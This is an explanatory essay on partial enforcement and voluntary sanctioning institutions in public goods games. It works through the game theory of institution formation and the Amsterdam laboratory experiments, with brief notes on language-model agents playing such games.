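# Partial enforcement and self-chosen sanctioning institutions among AI agents

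## What partial enforcement means, and why forming an institution is itself a dilemma

Partial enforcement means enforcing a shared obligation against only some of those who benefit when others meet it. Suppose four software agents, each working for a different firm, use the same database, and each ought to spend some time correcting errors in the records. Three of them agree to let a monitor check their work and fine any of them that skips it. The fourth declines, so the monitor cannot fine it, but it still benefits from the corrected records as much as the others do. The three must decide whether to go ahead without the fourth or drop the plan.

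A sanctioning institution monitors its members' contributions and punishes those who fall short. A full institution binds everyone who benefits from the shared good, while a partial institution binds only some of them. Economists have long studied how people set up such institutions and when they refuse to. More recently, researchers have put AI agents in the same position.

### The public goods game

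The standard model of the database problem is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment of w tokens and contributes some amount g to a common pool, keeping the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. In the notation of Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, player i earns

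πᵢ = w − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The number a is the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each player gets back from one token contributed by anyone. Many papers give the multiplier instead, which can be divided by the number of players, n, to get a. The game is a dilemma when a is below 1, so a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, and na is above 1, so the group as a whole gets back more than a token.

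In one of Kosfeld and colleagues' experiments, four players have 20 tokens each and the return is 0.4. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 no matter what the others do, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. A player who cares only about its own tokens therefore contributes nothing. The payoffs below follow from the formula when each player contributes either everything or nothing.

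| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

All four players prefer the 32 tokens in the bottom row to the 20 in the top row. But any single player in the bottom row can raise its payoff to 44 by keeping its endowment, and the same temptation exists in every other row. A free rider gives in to this temptation, contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute.

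The prediction of zero contribution assumes purely self-interested players. In experiments with exactly these values, people start by contributing about half their endowment, and their contributions then fall towards zero without reaching it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used this pattern as a benchmark for six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, in the same ten-round game. The models' contributions held level or rose. Although the study tested only a single family of fairly small models, the results are reason enough to treat the equilibrium as a baseline for comparison and not as a forecast of how people or models will behave.

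### Who punishes, and who pays for it

The obvious remedy for free riding is to penalize it. Under peer punishment, players see what the others contributed and can then spend their own tokens to take tokens away from someone. Under central punishment, a shared authority or fund imposes the penalties, as a court or a trade association's arbitration board does. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compare paying into a punishment fund to paying for a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands. Peer punishers pay only when there is somebody to punish, while contributors to a fund pay in advance, even if nobody offends.

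Either way, punishment uses up resources, and a group can end up with more contributions but less wealth. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) measured this for peer punishment in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, with 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game. They ran the games in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. It also lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. A second wave, with fewer versions and more groups playing each, found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, that could just about be chance.

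But the averages combine very different results. Depending on the rules of the game, punishment cut efficiency by as much as 44% or raised it by as much as 43%, and the best single predictor of its effect was whether the players could talk to each other. So an agent may turn down a punishment scheme because the scheme would lower efficiency, not because the agent wants to free-ride.

### The second-order free-rider problem

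Even if everyone knows that a sanctioning scheme is good, somebody still has to supply it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people in a large group will work for a common goal only if they face a "selective incentive", a reward for those who help or a penalty for those who don't. The sociologist Pamela Oliver replied to Olson and his critics in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), which considers the people who provide these incentives. Punishing a shirker benefits everyone in the group, so punishing is itself a public good, and people can free-ride on that too.

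In the four-player game, for example, suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, but a fine would make the fourth contribute fully. The fourth player's 20 tokens would then add 8 to the earnings of each of the other three. If imposing the fine costs 5 tokens, the player who imposes it gains 3 and the other two gain 8 each, so each would rather let someone else impose it. If the fine costs 10, no player will pay for it alone, even though the fourth player's contribution would earn the three a total of 24.

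Some of Olson's critics had gone further, arguing that if it is irrational to contribute to a common goal, it must be just as irrational to spend resources getting others to contribute, so selective incentives can't explain anything. Oliver answered that the two decisions have different costs and returns. A player who would lose by contributing may still gain by punishing, as the player with the 5-token fine does, because one fine can change what somebody else does with 20 tokens. Oliver's condition for punishing is that the expected gain from changing other people's behavior exceeds the cost, which is true in some cases and not in others.

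Oliver also noticed that rewarding cooperation takes more resources as more people cooperate, while punishing shirking takes fewer, and the penalty goes unused if everyone cooperates. That makes punishment attractive for getting everyone to take part, though Oliver warned that it can also cause hostility that disrupts the cooperation it was meant to secure.

Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the second-order problem, because someone then has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on. Sigmund and colleagues also point out a practical problem, which is that when everyone is contributing, a player who would never punish looks exactly like one who would. A fund makes such players visible, since it's clear in advance who has paid in.

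Setting up an institution raises a similar problem. Kosfeld and colleagues call it the "dilemma of endogenous institution formation" because everyone gains if the institution exists, but each player gains more if only the others form it. With the payoffs in the table, each of the four database agents earns 32 tokens if all of them accept the monitor. If three accept it and the fourth stays out, the three earn 24 each and the fourth earns 44. These figures assume that the monitor works for free, so the fourth agent's extra 12 tokens come from avoiding the obligation to contribute, and cheaper monitoring would not remove its incentive to stay out.

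### Three meanings of "partial"

In the database case, enforcement is partial because it doesn't cover everyone who benefits. The monitor may see everything its three members do and fine every lapse, but it has no power over the one beneficiary who isn't a member.

Enforcement can also be partial because some conduct goes unobserved. A tax office that receives reports of wages but not of cash sales covers everybody but monitors only some of their conduct. Among AI agents, the system's designer often decides how much is visible. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model play six different games and varied how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. In the public goods game, the group did best when the copies saw nobody's individual moves. The experiment had no punishment,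 and Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents copied the free riding they saw. Enforcement depends on visibility, but visibility without a penalty can make things worse.

Finally, an enforcer may watch everyone but punish only some offenders, as traffic police do when they stop the fastest car. This can be deliberate. In a mechanism that Andreoni and Gee (2012) studied, the enforcer punishes only the biggest offender, so it needs exact information about only the two biggest offenders.

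These gaps can occur together, but coverage is the main subject here. A player whom the monitor misses, or who is only the second-worst offender, is still under the rules and may be caught next time. A non-member cannot be punished as long as it stays out, and the members have to decide whether to bind themselves knowing this.

In *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) reviewed 38 experiments in which players choose their own rules. They sorted the experiments by whether the benefits of cooperation stay within a subgroup or reach the whole population, and by whether a rule binds only those who opt for it or, after a vote, everyone. Non-members can free-ride on members only where the benefits reach everyone and the rule binds only volunteers. International treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases are the usual example. Most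 of the experiments instead use a vote that binds the whole group. As Kosfeld and colleagues pointed out in the 2006 working-paper version of their study, a design that either brings everyone under the rule or excludes outsiders from the benefits removes the second-order problem before the game begins.

### Disliking unequal payoffs

On material payoffs alone, the three willing agents should go ahead. They earn 24 with the institution and 20 without it. But they would also be paying for the fourth agent's 44, and people often care about that sort of thing. Economists call the attitude inequity aversion. The usual formula for it comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. If xᵢ is player i's material payoff, the player's utility is

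Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The parameter α (alpha) measures how much the player dislikes earning less than others, and β (beta) how much it dislikes earning more. Dividing by n − 1 keeps these feelings from growing in importance merely because the group is larger. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. With two players, someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead over the other, which seems implausible. They put no ceiling on α. A player with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from someone richer, and they think that some people are like this.

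Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. At the average α, a member's 24 tokens are worth about 20.9 to it when one of the three other players earns 20 more, which is barely better than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed. For a member with an α of 1, they are worth 17.3, so it would prefer no institution. At the average β, the outsider's dislike of earning more than the others is too weak to make it join, because its 44 tokens are still worth about 37.4 to it, well above the 32 it would get by joining.

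The formula accounts for outcomes but not intentions, so it treats a player who lacks the resources to join the same as one who refuses. It also assumes that players compare themselves with everyone else in the game and regard equal payoffs as fair. Fehr and Schmidt justify these assumptions by noting that people enter the laboratory as equals, which is often untrue outside it.

### The agents and the evidence

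In the experiments on AI, a language-model agent is a large language model that is prompted with the rules of the game, its own past decisions and a record of what the others did, and replies with a decision. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent also writes a justification for each choice, and the prompt does not give it a goal.

Four bodies of evidence bear on whether partial institutions form. Game theory predicts what players with given preferences would do. Laboratory experiments, mostly by economists, show what people do when real money is at stake. In computer simulations, large populations of simple programmed players copy whichever strategies earn the most, so a sense of fairness plays no part in forming institutions unless the programmer included one. Experiments with language models are the newest, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and the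 hardest to generalize from. Many use a single model or models since surpassed by newer ones, and the tokens an agent wins or loses are only numbers in its prompt.

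## Why theory predicts an institution that covers only some players

If the four database agents care only about their own tokens, game theory's most precise prediction is that three of them accept the monitor and the fourth free-rides. Kosfeld and colleagues derived this prediction from their institution formation game, which extends the model in Okada's *The possibility of cooperation in an n-person prisoners' dilemma with institutional arrangements* (1993). In Okada's model, the members also bargain over how heavy the punishment should be. Kosfeld and colleagues set the punishment in advance, which leaves only the question of who joins.

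### The rules

The game has three stages.

1. **Participation.** All players announce at the same time whether they are willing to join an institution that punishes any member who contributes less than its full endowment. Those who say yes are the participants.
2. **Implementation.** The participants learn how many of them there are and then vote. Under the unanimity rule, the institution takes effect only if every participant votes for it. They then become members and split its cost, c, equally. Nobody can draft a player who didn't offer to join.
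3. **Contribution.** All players decide how much to contribute. The institution fines members who fall short but has no power over non-members. If the vote failed, there are no fines.

The fine equals the amount a member holds back. A member who withholds x tokens gives up the ax tokens they would have returned, so withholding gains it (1 − a)x before the fine and loses it ax after the fine. Members therefore contribute everything, and non-members, who face no fine, contribute nothing. With s members, the pool before multiplication is sw, and the payoffs are:

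- each member: asw − c/s
- each non-member: w + asw
- everyone, if there is no institution: w

A non-member always earns w + c/s more than a member, which is the endowment it kept plus the share of the cost it didn't pay.

### The threshold

Participants gain from going ahead only if

asw − c/s > w

The threshold size, s*, is the smallest s that satisfies this condition. It is never 1, because a lone member would get back only part of its contribution and pay the whole cost. Each extra member adds a contribution and lowers every member's share of the cost, so every size above s* also satisfies the condition. A threshold exists within the group as long as full membership is worth its cost, meaning (an − 1)nw > c.

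Kosfeld and colleagues used two versions of the game. One was the four-player game described earlier, with a return of 0.4, and the other had a return of 0.65. The institution cost 2 tokens in both.

| Members | Low return (a = 0.4): each member | Low return: each non-member | High return (a = 0.65): each member | High return: each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
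| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

In the low-return game, two members would earn 15 each, less than the 20 they start with, so an institution needs at least three members to be worthwhile. In the high-return game, two are enough. A more valuable public good therefore lowers the threshold, but if only the minimum number join, the group gets a smaller share of the possible gain. With three members, the group in the low-return game gains 34 of the 46 tokens it could gain from full membership, while with two members, the group in the high-return game gains 62 of a possible 126.

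A more expensive monitor can raise the group's total earnings. If the monitor in the low-return game cost 12 tokens instead of 2, three members would only break even, so the threshold would rise to four. All four players would then have to join, and each would earn 29 tokens. Their total of 116 is slightly more than the 114 the group earns when the monitor costs 2 and one player stays out.

The condition doesn't include the number of players, n. With ten players and a return of 0.4, the threshold is still three, so three members would earn 23.3 each, while under full membership everyone would earn 79.8. This assumes that sharing the good among more players doesn't reduce its value to each of them. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, the return per player shrinks as the group grows, and the threshold stays at a little over 62.5% of the group, ignoring the cost.

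### Why exactly the threshold number join

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a game with stages, theorists usually also require each later stage to be in equilibrium whatever happened before it. That requirement, called subgame perfection, rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. An equilibrium is strict if any player that changed its own strategy alone would do worse.

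Kosfeld and colleagues proved that s* is the only institution size possible in a strict equilibrium. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where members contribute everything and non-members nothing.

Next comes the vote. Suppose at least s* players have offered to join. If all of them vote yes, any one who switched to no would sink the institution and end up with w, which is less than it earns as a member, so unanimous acceptance is strict. If all of them vote no, one player switching to yes changes nothing, so unanimous rejection is an equilibrium but not a strict one. Strictness therefore means that every institution with s* or more participants goes ahead. With fewer than s*, the vote fails in every equilibrium. (Some of the voters may then be indifferent, because another's no has already settled the matter, so strictness can only choose between outcomes at or above the threshold.)

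That leaves the decision to participate, with four cases:

- **More than s* participants.** If one leaves, enough remain for the institution to go ahead without it. The one that leaves keeps its endowment, loses the return on its own contribution and avoids its share of the cost, for a net gain of (1 − a)w + c/s. In the low-return game with all four players in, leaving raises a player's earnings from 31.5 to 44. So this can't be an equilibrium.
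- **Exactly s* participants.** If one leaves, the others vote the institution down, and the one that left falls from 23.3 to 20. If the non-member joins, it falls from 44 to 31.5. Everyone loses by changing course, so this is a strict equilibrium.
- **One short of s*.** The institution fails and everyone has 20. Any player still outside could make it viable by joining, and would then earn 23.3, so this isn't an equilibrium either.
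- **Two or more short.** No single player can change the outcome. This is an equilibrium, but not a strict one.

A member of the three-player institution would rather be the one player outside. It stays because it is pivotal, meaning the institution would collapse without it, and it would then get 20 instead of 23.3. Kosfeld and colleagues point out a similar result from the economist Scott Barrett, who found in 1994 that self-enforcing environmental treaties may have only a small group of signatories.

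### Larger institutions, and none at all

Without the strictness requirement, the game has many more equilibria. For any size from s* to n, there is an equilibrium in which exactly that many players join. In the 2006 version of the paper, Kosfeld and colleagues built these equilibria from what they call a disciplinary strategy, in which participants accept an institution of the intended size and reject any other, even one that would benefit them.

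Suppose the intended size is four. In the low-return game, a player thinking of leaving the full institution expects the other three to vote down a smaller one. It therefore expects to earn 20 if it leaves, rather than the 44 it would earn if the other three formed an institution without it. Staying earns it 31.5, so it stays. This outcome would give the group its highest total payoff and all four players the same payoff.

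The threat to vote no when only three have joined is weakly dominated, meaning that voting yes never does worse and sometimes does better. If either of the other two participants votes no, a participant's own vote makes no difference. If both vote yes, the participant earns 23.3 by voting yes and 20 by voting no. The threat is subgame perfect only because, when at least two participants vote no, neither can save the institution by changing its own vote. Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that players who want only tokens could commit to carrying out the threat. However, people in their experiment did mostly reject partial institutions.

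Having no institution is also an equilibrium, whatever the number of participants. If everyone expects every vote to fail, it doesn't matter who joins or how anyone votes. Okada notes in *Cooperation and Institution in Games* (2015) that this indifference is why the equilibrium isn't strict. But if a group starts out pessimistic, no single player can get it out of this equilibrium.

The proof also does not determine which players join. In the low-return game, any three of the four players can be the members, and the one left out is better off than they are.

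### When players dislike inequality

The threat to reject becomes credible if participants are averse enough to inequality. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a member of a partial institution loses α(n − s)/(n − 1) × (w + c/s) in utility because non-members earn more. With three members in the low-return game, each member's utility is 23.3 − 6.9α, which falls below 20 when α exceeds 0.48. That threshold is just above the average α that Nunnari and Pozzi found.

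In the low-return game, two players with an α above 0.48 are enough to make full membership the only equilibrium with an institution. Any three of the four players must include at least one of those two, and a single veto stops the institution from forming. With only one such player, the other three could form an institution on their own. In general, Kosfeld and colleagues showed that two sufficiently averse players make full membership a strict equilibrium, and that n − 1 of them guarantee that no smaller institution can form.

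When returns are higher, a participant gives up more by rejecting an institution. In the high-return game, a participant needs an α above 2.66 to turn down a three-member institution. (The paper prints 2.23, but its formula gives that value for a return of 0.6, not 0.65.) Members of a two-member institution earn much less, and two free riders earn more than they do, so an α of 0.36 is enough for a participant to reject it. An average player would therefore refuse the two-member institution that the standard theory predicts but accept one with three members.

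A non-member that dislikes being ahead strongly enough (β above 1 − a, or 0.6 in the low-return game) will voluntarily contribute its full endowment, because it values narrowing its lead more than keeping the tokens. Its only gain from staying out is then avoiding its share of the monitor's cost. If the other three players are members and its β exceeds 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 with four players, it will join to remove even that small advantage.

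### Repetition, majority voting and weak punishment

Playing the game repeatedly makes the prediction less precise. Kosfeld and colleagues showed that in a game with a known number of rounds, any sequence of institution sizes is an equilibrium as long as each size is either zero or between s* and n, because players can follow the equilibrium intended for each round whatever happened earlier. With three possible sizes a round (zero, three and four), 20 rounds of the low-return game allow about 3.5 billion sequences. In some equilibria, the players take turns free riding. This removes the unfairness over time, but each player averages 28.5 tokens a round, three fewer than under permanent full membership.

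A group can grow over time if the game has no fixed end and the group can renegotiate. Okada describes a 2012 model, developed with Maruta, in which members cooperate only as long as all of them have done so before, nobody ever leaves and outsiders can join in later rounds. The group grows until no further expansion would benefit everyone. With a return of 0.4 and no monitoring cost, a non-member who joins gives up 20 tokens and gets back 8 for each player who joins at the same moment, itself included, so outsiders will join only if at least three do so together. With ten players, the group therefore keeps growing until at most two are outside, but with four players it can stop at three members. If members can't leave, renegotiation reduces free riding when there are many players, but doesn't necessarily end it.

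If majority voting replaces unanimity, the proof above fails at the voting stage. When three participants vote and two votes suffice, no single vote changes the outcome if all three vote yes, so no participant strictly prefers to vote yes. The predicted size still holds if participants avoid weakly dominated votes, because they then accept every institution that would benefit them and reject every one that wouldn't. Majority voting also makes the threat against outsiders harder to sustain. Under unanimity, two no votes among three selfish participants are enough to block a worthwhile institution, since neither voter can change the outcome by switching alone. Under majority rule all three must vote no, because if one votes yes, either of the others would gain by switching to yes and passing the institution. A single participant who resents free riders can also no longer veto the institution,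 although it can still decline to join.

The theory also assumes that the monitor catches every lapse and that the fine is large enough to deter lapses. If detection is imperfect and the fine still equals the amount withheld, the monitor must catch more than a share 1 − a of lapses to deter a player who cares only about average earnings. This threshold is 60% in the low-return game and 35% in the high-return game. A larger fine can make up for poorer detection. But if the expected fine is too small, members withhold everything and pay for a monitor that achieves nothing, so no institution is worth forming, whatever its size. Kosfeld and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to any arrangement that gives its members a reason to comply, including an agreement to stop cooperating if anyone defects.

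### Does the result survive in large groups?

Mancur Olson, whose work on selective incentives started much of this debate, and the economist Avinash Dixit later challenged the Coase theorem, the claim that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear, everyone is fully informed and bargaining costs nothing. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that a truly voluntary agreement must also let people decide whether to bargain at all. In their game, players first choose separately whether to participate, and those who do then bargain over whether to provide a public good that everyone will enjoy.

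Like Okada in 1993, Dixit and Olson studied identical players who all participate with the same probability because they cannot agree on who will stay out. Okada had proved that this probability falls towards zero as the group grows. Dixit and Olson found a similar decline in simulations, and according to Healy's (2007) summary in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, the chance of an efficient outcome also falls.

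The institution formation game has an equilibrium of this kind as well. Suppose that in the low-return game each player joins with probability p, and that participants accept any institution of three or more. A player's decision to join matters in only two situations. If exactly two of the other three have joined, joining creates the institution and gains the player 3.3 tokens. If all three have joined, joining throws away a free ride and costs it 12.5. The gain and the loss balance when

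3p²(1 − p) × 3.3 = p³ × 12.5

which gives a p of about 0.44. Enough players then join only 23% of the time. With ten players and the same return, each joins with a probability of about 9%, and an institution forms only about 5% of the time, even though it still needs just three members.

The two models differ less on incentives than on whether players can sort themselves into members and free riders. Kosfeld and colleagues' strict equilibrium assumes that exactly three players know they are the three members. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, think identical players would find this difficult, which is one of their reasons for studying the case where everyone randomizes. A history of play, a fixed order of joining or a public list of who has signed up could help. Dixit and Olson's assumption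 seems more natural to me for a single round with simultaneous decisions.

The two games also differ in the kind of public good and in how participants decide. In Dixit and Olson's game, the public good is all or nothing, so once enough people pay for it, everyone has all of it and the group loses nothing from those who stayed out. In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, each non-member withholds a contribution that would have been worth more to the group than to the non-member, so a partial institution always forgoes some of the possible benefit. Dixit and Olson's participants bargain to the best available agreement, while Kosfeld and colleagues' participants vote and can refuse a good institution in the hope of a better one.

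Dixit and Olson also found an efficient equilibrium, but showed that even a very small cost of taking part can destroy it. The three-member institution withstands such a cost better because each member would lose 3.3 tokens by leaving. A participation fee of one token wouldn't change anyone's decision, provided the players already know who the members are. Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion, so participation is no longer voluntary.

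*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) criticizes their argument on the grounds that the game has efficient equilibria, and it isn't obvious why players couldn't coordinate on one. But the paper also strengthens the case against Coase with an example of a good that its owners can withhold. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good one costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so each gains 8 if they buy it together. If one family refuses to take part, the other will buy a cheaper cable for 25 that is worth 20 to each, and then sell access to its neighbor for 10. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by joining, and the family that bought the cable gains 5. Being able to exclude outsiders doesn't stop free riding if the members will want to sell them access later.

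A more effective arrangement may also attract fewer members. Wakayama and Yamato compared a mechanism that gives participants the best possible outcome with one in which participants contribute what they like. In one two-player example, each player joined the better mechanism 95% of the time and the weaker one 90% of the time. As the number of players grew, participation became higher under the weaker mechanism. If the public good was valuable enough, the weaker mechanism could leave everyone better off in large enough groups.

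People seem to do better than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the game in a laboratory and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially when there were more players. Letting players talk beforehand made little difference.

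## The first laboratory test: people reject partial institutions

When Kosfeld and colleagues ran the institution formation game with people at the University of Amsterdam, most of the institutions that formed covered all four players. Groups seldom formed the partial institutions that the strict equilibrium predicts, which have three members in the low-return game and two in the high-return game. When only some players offered to join, the vote usually failed, even if the institution would have left its members better off.

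### The Amsterdam experiment

The main experiment involved 164 people, in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. Eleven groups played the low-return game (a = 0.4) and eleven played the high-return game (a = 0.65), and all of these groups could form an institution in every round. The control groups played the ordinary public goods game, ten at the low return and nine at the high return. Nobody played more than one version. A session lasted about two hours, and people earned €23.90 on average.

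The rules followed the theoretical model, except that an institution automatically contributed all its members' tokens. Kosfeld and colleagues did this to study whether people form an institution separately from whether it can enforce its rules. To check whether automatic contributions affected the results, they ran the low-return game with another 52 people, whose institutions let members withhold tokens but fined them enough to make withholding unprofitable. Those groups took longer to learn the game but did not otherwise differ significantly.

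The experimenters avoided the words "organization" and "institution" in the instructions and asked players whether they were willing to bind themselves to contributing everything. After answering, each player estimated how many people in the group had said yes, and earned more for an accurate estimate.

### How the votes went

At least one player offered to join in every round of the low-return game and in all but four rounds of the high-return game. An institution took effect in 95 of the 220 low-return rounds (43%) and 132 of the 220 high-return rounds (60%). The published paper gives 61% for the high-return game because it leaves out the four rounds in which nobody offered. The difference between the two games could be due to chance.

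| Players who offered to join | Low return: votes that passed | High return: votes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 2 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| 3 | 15 of 65 (23%) | 22 of 59 (37%) |
| 4 | 79 of 114 (69%) | 90 of 99 (91%) |

In the low-return game, 83% of the institutions that formed were full and 16% were exactly the threshold size. In the high-return game, the shares were 68% and 11%. The threshold worked well as a minimum, since only six of the 227 institutions were smaller. Five of those six consisted of a single player in the high-return game who had agreed to contribute everything alone.

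Groups needed time to learn to form institutions. In the low-return game, only one or two of the eleven groups formed one in the early rounds, while eight did in rounds 18 and 19. In the high-return game, the number rose from four groups at the start to all eleven in round 19. Full institutions accounted for the whole increase. Votes on them also became more likely to pass. In the last five rounds of the low-return game, 94% of votes succeeded when all four players were willing to join. By contrast, Dannenberg and Gallier point out that players became more likely to reject profitable partial institutions as the experiment went on.

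These figures are group pass rates, and under the unanimity rule one no vote blocks an institution. If players vote independently, a 23% pass rate among three people means that each votes yes about 61% of the time. So most individual votes on three-member institutions may have been in favor, even in the low-return game. A later version of the experiment supports this reading. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) reports that in its four-player groups, which largely replicated the Amsterdam results, 76% of individual votes favored a three-member institution but only 44% of the institutions passed. When all four Amsterdam players were willing, the same calculation gives a yes vote about 91% of the time. An explanation therefore has to account for the drop in individual support from about 91% to 61% when one player stayed out.

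It is unlikely that players were aiming for an institution of the threshold size and exceeded it by accident, because those who offered to join mostly expected everyone to join. On average, these players put a 65% chance on everyone joining in the low-return game and 22% on exactly three, the threshold size. In the high-return game, where the threshold was two, they put 61% on everyone and 12% on exactly two. Their estimates for everyone joining were about right. When a player had offered to join, all four players were willing in 63% of cases in the low-return game and 59% in the high-return game.

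The players who stayed out had less reason to be confident. In the low-return game, they estimated a 31% chance that all three other players would join, according to the 2006 version of the paper by Kosfeld and colleagues. All three did join 42% of the time, but they then usually voted the institution down. A low-return player who stayed out had an institution to free-ride on only 11% of the time, compared with 32% in the high-return game.

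### Contributions and earnings

The chance to form an institution clearly helped groups in the low-return game. Efficiency is again the share of the maximum possible gain that a group achieved. A group would achieve the maximum if every member contributed fully without paying for an institution.

| | Low return: institutions possible | Low return: control | High return: institutions possible | High return: control |
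|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 10.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Average contribution, last round | 11.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Efficiency, all rounds | 51% | 25% | 70% | 62% |
| Efficiency, last six rounds | 62% | 9% | 77% | 52% |

In the high-return game, the overall difference could easily be chance. The control groups contributed a lot without any institution. The two sets of groups diverged only in the last six rounds, and even there the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.10).

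Trying and failing to form an institution may also make players contribute less. In high-return rounds that ended without an institution, players contributed 8.5 tokens on average, compared with 12.4 in the control groups, which could not form one. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that the failure itself reduced voluntary contributions. But groups that can't agree on an institution are probably less cooperative to begin with, which would produce such a gap even if the failed votes had no effect. In the low-return game, the averages were 4.2 and 5.0, too close to tell apart.

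### Dislike of unequal payoffs

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to fairness. This can account for the votes only if enough people have a strong enough dislike of earning less than others (α) to refuse a partial institution.

Fehr and Schmidt worked out a rough distribution of α from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who refuses any offer below a quarter of the money has an α of 0.5, and someone who refuses any offer below a third has an α of 1. From the offers people refused in many such experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4.

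Neither paper applies this distribution to the Amsterdam votes. The calculation here assumes that the participants are a random sample and vote independently. For example, if 70% of people would refuse a three-member institution, the probability that all three participants accept it is 0.3³, or about 3%. The upper part of the table assumes that non-members contribute nothing and that nobody contributes without an institution. The lower part uses the average contributions that players actually made in each situation.

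| | Low return, three willing | High return, two willing | High return, three willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No voluntary contributions** | | | |
| A participant refuses if α exceeds | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.66 |
| Share of people who refuse | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Predicted share of votes that pass | 3% | 9% | 73% |
| **Actual average contributions** | | | |
| A participant refuses if α exceeds | 0.58 | 0.62 | 3.21 |
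| Share of people who refuse | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted share of votes that pass | 22% | 36% | 73% |
| **Votes that did pass** | 23% | 38% | 37% |

The lower part is more realistic, because many players gave something voluntarily. According to the 2006 paper by Kosfeld and colleagues, when others had formed an institution, non-members contributed an average of 5.4 tokens in the low-return game and 10.1 in the high-return game, compared with 3.9 and 7.2 for players who stayed out when no institution formed. Either a strong dislike of being ahead or a preference for cooperating when others do would explain this generosity. Non-members' contributions make a partial institution more attractive, since members earn more and the non-member's lead shrinks. But players also contributed when there was no institution, so members lose less by refusing to form one.

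With these contributions included, inequity aversion predicts the results in the first two columns almost exactly. Some of that accuracy is luck. Fehr and Schmidt's distribution puts 30% of people at an α of exactly 0.5, so moving the low-return threshold slightly, from 0.48 to 0.58, changes the prediction from 3% to 22%.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. A three-member institution in the high-return game was so profitable that only very inequity-averse players should have rejected it, yet nearly two-thirds of the votes failed. For that many votes to fail, about 28% of participants would have to vote no, but only 10% of people in the distribution have a high enough α. Votes among three willing players passed more often in the high-return game than in the low-return game (37% against 23%), as inequity aversion predicts, but it predicts a much larger increase.

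Fehr and Schmidt's distribution may be wrong, at least for these students. Detemple and Kosfeld found that in their four-player groups, after allowing for actual contributions, a participant needed an α of at least 1.24 to refuse a three-member institution. In an earlier experiment that measured α directly, roughly 30% of the students had an α about that high, whereas the distribution puts only 10% of people above that level. If more people were at the upper end, inequity aversion could account for many more of the refusals.

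### Refusing in order to bring the outsider back

Even a player who cares only about their own earnings could have reason to vote no. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so giving up tokens in one round could raise a player's later earnings if it persuaded the missing player to join. In the low-return game, refusing a three-member institution costs each participant 3.3 tokens if nobody then contributes. If the fourth player joins in the next round, each of the others earns 31.5 tokens instead of 23.3, and this gain of 8.2 more than makes up for the loss. In the high-return game, refusing costs 18.3 tokens and full membership gains 13.2 per round, so the fourth player has to stay for two rounds to make up for the loss.

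This is the disciplinary strategy from the theory of the game. Because the game is repeated, even players who want only tokens have a reason to carry out the threat, at least until the last round.

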